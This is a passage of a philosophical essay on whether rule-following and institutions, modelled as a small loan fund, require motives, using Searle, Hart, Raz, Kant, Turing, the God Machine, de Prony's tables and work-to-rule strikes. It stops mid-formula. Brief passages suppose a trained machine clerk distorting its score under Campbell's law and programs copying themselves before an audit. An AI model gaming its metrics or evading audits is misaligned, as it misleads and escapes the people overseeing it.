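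Compatibilists hold that an action can be both free and fully determined. Mele objects that Searle rules this view out by definition, whereas other philosophers who reject it try to show that it is false. Searle does give a reason in his lecture, which is that compatibilism changes the subject. Demonstrators who carry "Freedom Now" signs are not asking for an end to the laws of causation, but he is interested in whether anyone could have acted otherwise given exactly the same causes. He may be right that this is the interesting question about free will, but it does not follow that duties depend on the answer.

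A compatibilist can say that a duty has a function when it makes a difference to what someone does. The treasurer would give her brother a second loan if the members abolished the ban on them, whereas the addict would take the drug whatever he had promised. This difference would remain in a world where every event had a sufficient cause. The coded clerk does badly on this test because it would keep refusing second loans after the members had abolished the ban, until somebody changed the code. The language-model clerk does better if it stops refusing them when the ban is removed from its rulebook.

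Giovagnoli also defends what she calls a "compatibilist" view, though hers concerns human and artificial minds, and criticises Searle's reasons for rejecting the computational model. She draws on Robert Brandom, who asked in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) whether an algorithm could build the ability to use language from simpler abilities that do not involve language. If it could, a machine might take on commitments in much the same way as a person. Brandom was doubtful, because a speaker who learns a new fact has to see which of her other beliefs it affects and ignore an unlimited number of irrelevant connections, and he did not see how simpler abilities could combine to make this possible. He doubted whether machines could acquire a particular skill, whereas Searle's objection would apply however skilled they became.

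Searle's view of language raises a further difficulty. In a passage that appears in Starks's *Review of Making the Social World by John Searle (2010)*, he writes that "once you have language, it is inevitable that you will have deontology", because nobody can make an explicit statement or promise without creating a commitment. Suppose the language-model clerk writes to a member, "I will decide on your application by Friday." Either the clerk has committed itself or it has not made a promise. Searle would say it has not made a promise, because he believes, based on his Chinese Room argument, that running a program is not enough to understand language. But then the engineering argument gives no reason, independent of the Chinese Room, to doubt that machines can have duties. Anyone who rejects the Chinese Room can accept everything Searle says about language and duty and conclude that the clerk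 is bound.

An engineer who started from nothing would also face a problem that Butchard and D'Amico (2018) raise in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*. Searle explains obligations by people's attitudes, but those attitudes are themselves normative, so on some readings his explanation may be circular. To create a duty to repay, the engineer would have to make her machines recognise loans as binding, which already requires an idea of what one ought to do. She would need some account of where that idea comes from, such as Millikan's, which appeals to a history of selection. Human beings must have overcome the same difficulty at some point, so it does not count against machines in particular.

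### Reasons that belong to a group

Kaufmann finds the idea of desire-independent reasons in Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001) promising. Her main complaint is that Searle spoils it by starting with a solitary self that surveys its reasons and picks one to act on, whereas she thinks reasons for acting belong to a "we".

If a borrower's duty to repay the loan fund came entirely from her own decision to bind herself, it would be puzzling that she could not release herself the next morning by deciding again. The other members can release her, which is easier to understand if the reason to repay was partly theirs from the start. Searle can reply that every status depends on collective recognition. But he also holds that collective intentions exist entirely in individual heads, which is the sort of claim that worries Kaufmann.

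If she is right, it is a mistake to look for a gap inside the clerk instead of asking whether it is one of the "we", which depends partly on how the members treat it. Blunden makes a similar suggestion, taken from the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, that a person becomes free because somebody else recognises her as free and calls on her to use her freedom. Parents do this for children long before the children can live up to it. Members who ask the clerk to justify a refusal might be doing something similar. But recognition can't be sufficient, because a printer doesn't become free when people plead with it. Something in the child responds to the parents' demands and grows into them, so it would still be necessary to find out whether anything in the clerk itself does the same.

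In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, the philosopher Seumas Miller asks whether robots can act jointly with people and whether they can hold institutional roles beside them. His examples range from looking after the infirm to killing enemy combatants. On Miller's theory, people act jointly when each does their part to reach an end they all share. For example, two people carrying a piano upstairs both want it to reach the top, and each adjusts to the other. Institutions organise such action on a large scale, and each institutional role comes with tasks, rights and duties that serve the institution's ends.

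On Miller's theory, something can perform a role's tasks without occupying the role. The coded clerk performs a clerk's tasks, but it does not have the end of providing loans to people who need them, so on this theory the members are acting jointly with one another by means of the clerk. The difference affects who can be blamed when something goes wrong. If a nurse and a robot lift a patient together and drop him, the nurse can be partly to blame. If the robot has no ends and no understanding of its actions, any remaining blame has to go to other people, such as the hospital's managers or the robot's makers.

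The theory appears to allow for an institution in which machines do most of the work. A fund with 500 human members and no human staff would still have a shared purpose. The case is less clear if all but one member left. She could keep using the clerk to lend money, but nobody would share her purpose, and the fund would look more like her private business than an institution.

### Kant's devils

All these arguments are about what an agent must be like to recognise a duty. They do not explain why anyone would set up a fund or keep it going. *Searle's Foole* criticises Searle for promising a causal account of how people's intentions create social facts but leaving out motivation. It argues that without people's aims and interests, one cannot explain why one practice arose and another did not. The Foole is a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) who says it is reasonable to break an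 agreement whenever doing so pays.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claims that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants general laws because he needs them to survive, but would secretly like to exempt himself. They need a constitution under which their selfish attitudes hold one another in check, so that in public they behave as if they had none. Kant thinks this must be possible because it only requires knowing how to set selfish forces against each other, without making anyone a better person.

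A loan fund for devils would need deposits, fines and a reward for reporting cheats. The person collecting the fines would also be a devil, and she would accept a bribe from any borrower who offered her more than her wages. The fund could pay an auditor to watch her, but then the borrower could bribe them both. Kant raised this problem in a 1784 essay on universal history, where he wrote that human beings need a master, that the master will be another human being who needs a master, and that no perfect solution exists. The devils' best hope is to arrange the checks in a circle, so that everyone who watches is also watched. Equilibrium theories of institutions address when such arrangements are stable.

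If Kant's devils succeed, their society shows that institutions can work without moral motives, but not that they can work without any motives. The society works only if the devils want to survive and keep their money, and are clever enough to see what will happen if they cheat. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart mentions a different kind of devil, ready to destroy others whatever harm they suffer themselves, and says that rules of mutual restraint would be impossible among them.

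A program with no goals resembles neither devils nor angels. It will not steal from the fund, but fines cannot influence it. Programs given goals by their designers are closer to Kant's devils, though how close depends on the goals. For example, a ban that began the next day would not deter a program whose only goal was to complete as many transactions as possible before midnight.

The devils would also handle unexpected events badly. Suppose a network failure makes forty of them repay a day late. The forty will argue that the rule was never meant for such a case, and the rest will insist on the fines if they get a share of the money. Each side may have good arguments, but a devil in charge has no reason to care which are better unless he gains from it. The designers of the constitution could have rewarded him for sensible decisions, but then they would have needed somebody to recognise such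 decisions and report them honestly.

Searle would presumably deny that the devils owe one another anything, since a devil pays only when he expects to lose more by not paying. Searle also has an argument that the devils' selfish reasons depend on reasons of another kind. In another passage that Starks quotes, he says that creating the general field of desire-based reasons presupposed accepting a system of desire-independent ones. A devil may want a large balance in the ledger, but the balance has value only because others honour ledger entries. If honouring an entry means accepting it as binding, somebody in the society must be moved by more than selfishness. But it might only mean that each devil supplies goods in return for entries because he predicts that the next devil will do so too. Guala's view of money as a pattern of use suggests that this is enough to give the entries value.

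### Raz's angels

James Madison wrote in 1788 that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that angels would still have a use for law. They would not need police, since they always try to do the right thing, but they would still have to agree on which side of the road to drive on. They would benefit from a legislature to choose among acceptable arrangements, and from courts to settle honest disagreements about what happened or what a rule requires. Raz thought that human beings do need sanctions, but that sanctions are not part of what makes something a legal system.

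Obligations can guide even agents that have no inclinations apart from the rule, because obligations do more than overcome temptation. An angel who borrows from a fund, for example, needs to know whether to repay on the first of the month or the fifteenth. Once the fund has chosen the first, she has a new reason to pay then, even though she was never tempted to keep the money.

The angels' rules differ from a timetable, which imposes no obligations, and the difference appears when an angel disagrees with a decision. Suppose the angels' court finds that she still owes 50 euros, and she is convinced that it misread a receipt. If the ruling were only advice, she could weigh it against her own reading and keep the money. Raz thinks an authority's decisions give people what he calls exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. The angel can still believe the court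 was wrong and can appeal, but in the meantime she should not treat her own opinion as a reason to withhold the money.

Two conscientious machine clerks could still disagree about how to apply a rule. Suppose a network failure makes forty members of a fund late with their payments. One clerk might decide that the rule about late payment does not apply, and the other that it does and that waiving it would be unfair to members who had paid early to be safe. Neither is selfish, and both could give respectable reasons. But if each handled half of the late accounts, twenty members would pay a fine and twenty would not, so the fund needs a rule about who decides. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued more generally in 1995 that even morally perfect people would need government, because their knowledge is limited and they sincerely disagree about morality. Even if designers made every program well-intentioned,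 they would therefore still need to build institutions.

The angels have strong motives, even though they obey without any thought of reward and so may seem closer than the devils to machines without motives. They care about doing right, which is why they look for a court when they disagree. Two coded clerks that reached different totals would carry on with two ledgers, without trying to settle the difference, until somebody noticed.

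### Hart's sheep

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart says that a legal system needs a population that generally obeys the laws and officials who accept the rules that determine what counts as law, how to change it and how to decide disputes. Ordinary people can obey for any reason, including fear. In an extreme case, only officials would take the internal point of view. Hart calls such a society "deplorably sheeplike" and warns that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but he sees little reason to deny that it would have a legal system.

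So Hart's account does not require ordinary citizens to accept the law, and they could all be programs that merely conform to it. The fund's borrowers, for example, could be devices that repay automatically on the right day. Officials have to do more than conform, Hart explains, because the system would lose its unity if each judge applied the usual tests of legal validity only for his own part and did not criticise colleagues who applied different ones. Suppose the fund's rules require repayment within a month, and one clerk counts thirty days while another counts to the same date in the next month. If neither regards the other as mistaken, the fund soon has two repayment rules, and whether a member is in default depends on which clerk handles her loan.

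The officials need a common standard and a habit of correcting one another by it. Since any motive will do, as it did for the salaried judge, it is hard to say what would disqualify a machine. Two machine clerks could compare their calculations every night, flag any difference as an error and refuse to continue until they had resolved it. That would preserve the unity Hart was concerned about. It would not settle whether the clerks accepted the standard or only behaved as though they did, which is the problem of the internal point of view again. Hart's example of the sheep does not help with this problem, because the officials in it are human beings.

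A devil in office raises the same problem. He might criticise his colleagues' lapses in public while waiting for a safe opportunity to commit his own. Until then, he may be indistinguishable from an official who accepts the rules. The difference would matter when every official could profit by abandoning the rules at the same time, because only those who accepted them would have some reason to hold back.

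A thought experiment can remove memory as well as acceptance. Forgione (2024), in *Language and deontology in social ontology*, reports an example from the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, in which everybody at a wedding has Alzheimer's disease. The couple marry, but by the next morning they have forgotten it. Ferraris uses the example to show how much institutions depend on writing, since a certificate can preserve what nobody remembers. This seems to support a role for machines, which are good at keeping certificates, though the certificate is useful because people outside the wedding party know what a marriage is and can tell the couple what the paper means. If those people had forgotten too, the record would survive but would not establish for anyone that the couple were married.

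No single motive is necessary in all these societies. The devils have no moral concern, the angels need no fear of punishment, and most of Hart's population need not accept the rules. This does not show that an institution could lack all of these at once. The devils have self-interest, the angels have conscience, and Hart's society has its officials, so in each case somebody has a reason to notice when things go wrong and to do something about it. Hart's account also requires officials to treat deviations from the rules as mistakes, which devils may find hard to keep up.

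### Whether the stories are evidence

John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that thought experiments are arguments with picturesque details, and are only as good as those arguments. Raz's angels do well by this standard. A single coherent description of law without punishment refutes the claim that law by definition involves punishment, even though there are no angels. Hart's sheep are a similar counterexample to the claim that all citizens must accept their laws. Both cases are evidence about what a rule or a legal system needs in order to exist, and so about whether agents can create institutional facts.

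The machines in Searle's argument are harder to judge because our intuitions about them depend so much on how they are described. Daniel Dennett called such thought experiments "intuition pumps", with the Chinese Room in mind, and recommended changing the details to see whether the intuition survives. It seems obvious that giving duties to a clerk made of a few dozen lines of code is pointless, but this is much less obvious for the clerk that asks for a missing receipt, withdraws its refusal and reports its own mistake. Yet both clerks might be equally deterministic, so the intuition seems to depend on what the clerk can do, not on whether it has a gap. The intuition is therefore weak evidence that following a rule requires a gap.

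The experience of the gap cannot settle the matter either. Searle says that the feeling of freedom, though unavoidable, is no argument for the reality of free will. The feeling is evidence about what deciding is like for people, and each person can observe it only in herself. It does not show what deciding is like for a machine, or whether a machine would need such an experience to act on a rule.

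Intuitions are least useful for predicting whether agents will conform to rules and whether their institutions will last. Kant does not describe the devils' constitution in enough detail for anyone to check that it would work. Readers who find his claim plausible are probably imagining devils with human memory and common sense, who talk to one another and notice when a rule has stopped making sense. Programs may lack some of these abilities and have others that the imagined devils lack, such as the ability to make a thousand copies of themselves before an audit. Whether bribery would then grow faster than audits could detect it depends on quantities that the thought experiment does not specify.

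## Humans bound to mechanical rules: imagined and actual cases

The test can also start with ordinary people, who have many motives, instead of an imagined society whose members lack one. Their work is arranged so that what they want makes no difference to it. If the work still comes out right, those motives were not necessary for it. Philosophers have imagined several such arrangements, and employers and trade unions have tried a few.

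### Turing's human computer

The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) uses this human computer to explain the machine. The human computer follows a book of fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". He has as much paper as he needs and gets a different set of rules for each new job. In the machine, a table of instructions replaces the book, and a part called the control is built so that the machine necessarily carries out the instructions in the right order.

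The man could write a 7 where the book requires a 6, though he isn't permitted to, whereas the machine could do so only by breaking down. A norm therefore governs the man, while the machine is a case of regimentation. The man's private wishes are not supposed to affect any digit he writes, but he has to be willing to keep them out, even if he is thinking about something else while he works.

Turing's comparison is mainly about conformity. He claims that the machine can do whatever the man does under these conditions, and the claim doesn't depend on why the man does it. To program the machine, one asks the man how he does the work and translates his answer into instructions, which omit anything he forgets to mention. A loan clerk might say that she adds a fine whenever a repayment is late, but forget to mention that she rings the bank first when many repayments are late on the same day.

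Turing agrees that it seems impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A driver should stop at red and go at green, but a faulty light might show both. She may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause difficulty later. But Turing denies that this shows people are not machines. He distinguishes rules of conduct, which someone can be aware of and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man squeaks if you pinch him. People might obey a complete set of laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

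The distinction matters for whether machines could sustain the loan fund. If Turing is right, a machine might deal sensibly with forty repayments delayed by a network failure, but not by looking them up in the rulebook. Later in the paper he suggests that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation. A clerk with no authority to deviate from the rules would therefore lack what Turing thought difficult cases require.

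In 1946 or 1947, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate." He meant the abstract machines in Turing's 1936 paper, which made the idea of a mechanical procedure precise. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, reports the logician Robin Gandy's observation that Turing analysed how people calculate, not how calculating machines do, and that his abstract machines were the result. The abstract of a University of Göttingen talk, *Wittgenstein, Turing and Gödel*, raises the question of whether Wittgenstein meant to embrace or reject this model of human calculation. On either reading, it would be strange to doubt that people can work like Turing's machines, since the machines are a description of people doing so. But the machines may not follow rules in every sense that people do, because the description may have left out whatever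 the people needed to understand their instructions.

Wittgenstein was also interested in games whose rules lead to an instruction that makes no sense. In one such game, each rule on a numbered list generates a series of digits. A further rule takes the first digit of the first series, the second digit of the second series, and so on. If this rule is itself number ten on the list, its tenth digit has to be whatever its tenth digit is, so the instruction becomes, in Wittgenstein's words, "Do the same as you are doing".

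Something similar could happen in the fund. Suppose every borrower must pay the same interest rate as her guarantor, and through an oversight one member has guaranteed herself. The rule then requires only that her rate equal itself. Any rate would satisfy that, so there is no answer to whether the clerk has charged her the correct one. A human clerk would see the absurdity and ask the treasurer. A program that followed the instruction literally would keep looking up her guarantor's rate, which is her own, until somebody stopped it.

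Lupacchini quotes another remark by Wittgenstein, that the signs of mathematics must also have a use "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), outside mathematics. Without that use there would be only a game with signs. By analogy, entries in a ledger seem to need a use outside the ledger to create institutional facts. This is close to Guala's view that pelts become money when people trade with them.

### The Chinese Room

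The best-known example of a human working like a computer is John Searle's thought experiment. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program answers no, although the story does not mention this. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

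Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is alone in a locked room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he sends back answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has everything a computer running these rules as a program would have, Searle concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

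The case is mainly about following rules, and Searle is an excellent rule-follower. He understands his English instructions and does what they prescribe because they prescribe it. Suppose that the Chinese slips are loan applications, and that the English rules produce a refusal whenever the applicant already has a loan. Searle then follows a rule about shapes, but not the rule against second loans, which he has never heard of. Even if he wanted to approve every application, he wouldn't know which symbols to write. His motives for or against lending therefore have no effect on who gets a loan, unless he sabotages the process, for example by sending back symbols at random.

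The most common response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle infers that the system wouldn't either, because it would be just a part of him.

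The philosopher Jack Copeland has objected to this inference because what is true of a person need not be true of every part or process inside her. For example, the loan fund's treasurer could memorise the ledger and the rulebook and run the whole fund in her head. If the fund owed its depositors 10,000 euros, she would not necessarily owe them the money herself, even though everything the fund did would happen inside her.

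Searle could reply that the fund has a debt because people treat it as having one, whereas a system's understanding cannot depend on how observers treat it. He argues that if a suitable pattern of input and output were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand something too, since at some level of description it processes information. This seems a fair reply to someone who thinks the example proves that the system understands Chinese. It also means that the systems reply is stronger for institutions than for minds. Companies routinely have debts and contracts that none of their employees has personally, so the clerk in the room need not understand a loan for the fund to have granted one. However, people outside the room do understand the loan, and the case does not show what would happen if everybody were in such a room.

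The thought experiment also can't show that a rulebook could keep the fund going. Searle stipulates that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so his rules must produce a sensible answer to whatever anyone outside writes, including a note explaining that the network failed and forty repayments will be late. He assumes that someone could write such rules, although that was the difficult part.

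### Puppets and the God Machine

Kant considers, at the end of the Dialectic in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), what would happen if people could see God and eternity as clearly as they see anything else. They would obey the moral law, because punishment for breaking it would be certain. But most would obey out of fear, a few out of hope, and nobody out of duty. Their conduct would become mechanical, like a puppet show in which lifeless figures make all the right gestures.

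Kant's puppets have powerful motives. They resemble drivers on a road with a speed camera every ten metres, who would all stay below the limit without thinking about anyone's safety. Kant is therefore concerned with following rules in a moral sense and the worth of doing so. He does not suggest that the puppets would fail to do what the rules require, such as making a payment.

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a more direct interference with motives in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012). Their God Machine is a computer that monitors everybody's mind. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes it again in reply to a critic, the bioethicist John Harris. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided, the machine changes the person's mind within nanoseconds, without the person noticing.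 It leaves people free to commit lesser wrongs, such as petty theft. People can break the laws that already forbid the serious crimes, but the God Machine would apply regimentation to human beings by removing their ability to commit those crimes.

Harris (2010) had already objected to this sort of project in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. He takes his theme from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made human beings able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argues that without that freedom, good cannot be a choice, and there is no virtue in doing what one must. In *Moral Blindness*, his reply to Persson and Savulescu, Harris (2016) writes that a good person chooses, for a reason, not to do wrong, so someone who merely happens to do no evil is not thereby good.

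Persson and Savulescu answer with an example based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. Suppose your brain contains a mechanism that would make you decide to do the right thing if you were about to decide to do wrong. You decide to do the right thing for good reasons, so the mechanism never operates. You could not have decided otherwise, but you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Likewise, someone who stays in a room because she likes it there stays freely, even if the door is locked and she hasn't noticed.

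Harris replies that she has still lost something. If the government secretly cancels your passport, you are no longer free to travel, even if you never try to. Many seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it. If the God Machine replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, it would deprive them of a choice, even if none of them ever opened the bottle.

Both sides seem right about different things. The passport and the pills show that someone can lose a freedom without noticing, but not that the loss changes her reasons for acting. A person who has never considered murder refrains from it under the God Machine for the same reasons as before, so if she was following a moral rule, she still is. A would-be murderer whose mind the machine has changed only conforms to the rule. Harris's objection gives people a reason not to want the machine, but it doesn't show that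 following a rule requires the ability to break it.

Nobody could tell these two people apart by their actions. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people would seem unable to justifiably praise one another, or even themselves, for abstaining from grave wrongs. Since the machine works unnoticed, I might have a clean record only because of it and not know. A fund whose clerk makes second loans impossible has a milder version of this problem. If a member has never had two loans at once, the treasurer can't tell whether she respects the rule or has tried to get round it every week, unless the clerk also records the attempts.

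Some philosophers think good behaviour matters more than the freedom to behave badly. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes David DeGrazia's view that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is, which a potential murder victim would probably accept. But conduct can improve without any improvement in motives. As *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out, someone who has lost only the freedom to act may keep all her immoral motives, and those would matter again if whatever stopped her from acting on them failed.

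The God Machine also needs somebody to decide what counts as gravely wrong. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review its borderline cases. Killing and torturing innocent people would always be forbidden, and if the assembly were about to change that, the machine would change the members' minds. Harris thinks any such machine would have to think for itself. It might then decide that pleasure leads people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The example is far-fetched, but it reasonably suggests that an institution's rules still need interpreting even when people can't break them, and here the machine or its designers would do much of the interpreting. Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, argues that such power over people could make them unfree even if the machine intervened only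 when they chose to act immorally.

### De Prony's tables

Real employers cannot edit their employees' minds, but they can divide work into steps so small that a worker's mind has very little influence on the result. In the 1790s, the French government put the engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge of producing new mathematical tables for its decimal measures, which divided a right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90. He later said he got his method from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which each worker performs one small step, and that he decided to manufacture logarithms as others manufactured pins.

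Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines, described the organisation in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers and prepared the worksheets. Sixty to eighty human computers, more than four-fifths of the staff, then filled in the worksheets using only addition and subtraction. The results took up seventeen large folio volumes.

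The method of differences made this possible. Take a table of squares, which begins 1, 4, 9, 16. The gaps between these numbers are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Someone who has never heard of squares can therefore continue the table by adding 2 to the last gap, which gives 9, and adding 9 to the last square, which gives 25. The differences for logarithms never become exactly constant, but they are nearly constant over a short stretch of the table. The skilled staff could therefore work out the starting values for each stretch and leave the computers to fill in the rest.

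Errors are also easy to detect. If a bored computer writes 26 instead of 25 and carries on correctly, the next squares come out as 37 and 50 instead of 36 and 49, and every later one is too large by 1. Somebody who knows the correct value at the bottom of the sheet can detect the mistake without checking each line. De Prony also had two groups work independently so his staff could compare their results.

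According to Babbage, nine-tenths of the computers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. Perhaps the others knew enough to try shortcuts. But Babbage was writing more than thirty years later, and he had an interest in showing that calculation needed no understanding, since he wanted the British government to keep paying for his machine.

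The computers had motives of their own. They presumably wanted their wages, and historians often repeat a story that some were hairdressers whose aristocratic customers had fled or been guillotined. Pay could bring them to their desks and keep them from writing nonsense, but the number they were supposed to write did not depend on their pay, their opinions about logarithms or the Revolution, or whether they understood what the tables were for.

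De Prony's workshop is good evidence that people can conform to a rule, and produce something valuable, without understanding or caring about its purpose. It is weaker evidence about following a rule, as opposed to conforming to one, because the human computers must have understood what "add" meant, and that is enough to raise the regress about interpreting rules. It is no evidence about how institutional facts are created, because a logarithm has the same value whatever anyone believes.

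The project did depend on institutional facts, however. The government had arranged for the printer Firmin Didot to publish the tables, but it paid in assignats, the paper money of the Revolution. When people lost confidence in the assignats as money, their value collapsed and Didot could not complete the contract. The seventeen volumes of tables stayed in manuscript, although their arithmetic was correct.

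### Working to rule

Trade unions have used mechanical rule-following to put pressure on employers. In a work-to-rule protest, employees do exactly what the written rules require and no more. The work slows down and sometimes nearly stops, because the rules do not fully describe it.

American air traffic controllers worked to rule in July 1968. Their new union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, wanted more staff and better equipment, and it began a campaign called Operation Air Safety, in which members would keep aircraft as far apart as the manual required, generally three miles near airports. At busy times, controllers had been letting aircraft fly closer together, and their managers had tolerated it because the airports could not otherwise handle the traffic. On Friday 19 July, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's own history, about 1,900 aircraft were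 delayed taking off or landing in the New York area, some for as long as three hours.

A small increase in the spacing between aircraft can delay many flights. If aircraft approach a runway at 150 miles per hour, sixty can land in an hour when they are two and a half miles apart, but only fifty when they are three miles apart. If fifty-five arrive every hour, all of them can land at the closer spacing, but at three miles the queue grows by five each hour and may reach forty or fifty by evening. These figures are illustrative. New York's airports were already badly congested that summer, so the protest does not account for all 1,900 delays.

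British railway workers worked to rule during a pay dispute in the spring of 1972 and disrupted trains across the country. The government obtained a court order for a ballot, presumably hoping the workers were less militant than their leaders. The workers voted by more than five to one for further action. In court, the unions argued that nobody could break an employment contract by obeying the employer's own rulebook.

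The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Denning, one of the judges, imagined hiring a man to drive him to the station. Denning knows there is plenty of time, so he doesn't tell the man to hurry, and the man drives so slowly that Denning misses the train. The driver has done what the words of the contract required, but he did it to defeat the contract's purpose, and Denning had no doubt that this was a breach. He added that an employee may withdraw his goodwill and do no more than the contract requires, but may not set out to wreck the business.

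Denning's distinction points to the main difficulty with using these protests as evidence about machines, which is that the protesters were still acting on their motives. They wanted to cause disruption, and the rules left them plenty of opportunities. If the rules require a driver to inspect his engine but don't specify how long to take, he can take two minutes or forty. A machine with no motives has no reason to choose either, so how long it took would depend on its design.

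A successful work-to-rule therefore proves that conforming to those rules is not enough to provide the service. It doesn't prove that the service would fail whenever anyone conformed without caring, because protesters can use the freedom a rule leaves them to cause delays. How serious this confound is depends on the rule. A protester has a lot of freedom in an inspection of unspecified length, but much less under a three-mile minimum between aircraft. An indifferent program that kept aircraft three miles apart would have produced many of the same delays, although some controllers may have left four miles as part of the protest.

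### When staff stop caring

Other evidence comes from organisations whose staff lose interest without meaning to cause trouble. In *How Institutions Decay*, Lisa Herzog, Frank Hindriks and Rafael Wittek explain how this can happen even when the formal rules and budget stay the same. They define a strong institution as one whose participants have more motivation than they need to comply. Such an institution can therefore decay for some time before anyone breaks a rule, because participants at first lose only their surplus motivation.

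Their explanation relies on a psychological theory called goal framing. It holds that one of three aims is at the front of a person's mind at any moment, with the other two in the background: to do the right thing, to gain money or status, or to feel good now. The wish to do the right thing is usually the weakest and needs constant support, much of which comes from seeing colleagues act on it.

This support can fail because staff stop believing in what the organisation is doing. Herzog and colleagues retell a case study of a marketing company whose chief executive talked about equality and family values, and whose employees used to work long hours without extra pay. Then he decided to expand, and over three years the company grew from 12 employees and 300 projects a year to more than 30 employees and 770 projects. The number of projects per person stayed at about 25, so it can't explain what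 followed. The employees thought he had sacrificed the company's values for money, and after several more incidents they interpreted almost everything he did as hypocrisy. The case study describes anger and a loss of trust, feelings that Herzog and colleagues say are known to lead to absence, poorer work and less respect for an organisation's rules.

People can also lose the energy or hope to pursue a goal they still believe in. Volunteers at a centre for victims of sexual assault and domestic violence dropped out although they still supported its work, because they had expected to feel good about themselves and got too little help with their own pain and self-doubt. Money can drive out the wish to do the right thing. In a study that gave Dutch auditors hypothetical cases, those whose firms linked promotion to revenue were significantly more likely to accept risky clients, against professional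 standards, than those whose firms promoted by seniority.

These cases illustrate a theory, and each could have other explanations. The more serious problem with applying them to machines is that the employees always have some motive. As their wish to do the right thing weakens, the desire for money or an easier life takes over. A clerk consisting of a few dozen lines of code has no such desires. It can't become disillusioned with the treasurer or be tempted by seeing another clerk take a bribe. On this theory, it should be immune to the decay that Herzog and colleagues describe.

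A clerk trained to keep its score high poses a different problem. Herzog and colleagues discuss Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they will distort both the number and whatever it was supposed to measure. An office that must close a certain number of cases may move cases into other categories, or record cases as closed that nobody worked on. An agent can do this without resentment or greed, simply by pursuing the number, and a trained clerk might do so from its first day, with no earlier period of dedication to the work.

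De Prony's computers could do their work without any concern for its purpose, but an airport or a victims' centre could not run that way. The main reason is that the rules specified the computers' work much more completely. For each line of a prepared worksheet, the instructions determined the one correct number to write. The controllers' manual specified how far apart to keep two aircraft, but it could not specify how to land a whole evening's traffic before the passengers lost patience. A volunteer may have guidelines for talking to someone who has just been raped, but much of what makes her helpful is not in them.

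It also matters how easily someone else can check the work. Herzog and colleagues observe that managers can detect and punish a lack of motivation where they can see what each person contributes, as in some traditional industries, but that this is much harder in many office jobs. In de Prony's workshop the rules were complete and the results were easy to check, but work can have complete rules and still be hard to check. A nightwatchman may have clear instructions to try every door once an hour, and nobody will know whether he did.

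Only one of these things is likely to be a problem for a machine without goals. It will try every door even when nobody is watching, so it could do the nightwatchman's rounds better than a bored human. It won't do better when the instructions don't cover a situation, and if they are wrong, it will carry out the mistake as consistently as everything else. This happened on a large scale in Robodebt, the Australian government's automated welfare debt scheme. De Prony's computers relied on a dozen or so people to choose the formulas and prepare the sheets, which could not be done by addition and subtraction.

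Members of a loan fund could try to make their rules more complete. After the network failure, they might add a rule that nobody pays a fine for a delay the bank caused. If a flood closed half the town the following year while the bank was working perfectly, they would need another rule. A table of logarithms doesn't need this kind of revision, because 16 plus 9 is 25 in any circumstances.

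## Formal models: when rules hold without anyone caring about them

De Prony's computers followed their worksheets because somebody paid them, but people follow some rules without being paid. British drivers keep left because a driver who kept right would risk hitting oncoming cars. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in 1969 to explain conventions, and many economists and philosophers have since treated institutions as equilibria. If they are right, a rule can last without anybody valuing it, as long as nobody would gain by breaking it.

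### Hawks, Doves and owners

The Hawk-Dove game is a standard example from biology. John Maynard Smith used it to study why animals of the same species so often avoid serious fights. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury counts as −6. A Dove makes a show of wanting the prize but retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, which averages −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get 2 each on average.

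If p is the share of Hawks in the population, the average payoffs are:

Hawk: −1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 5p

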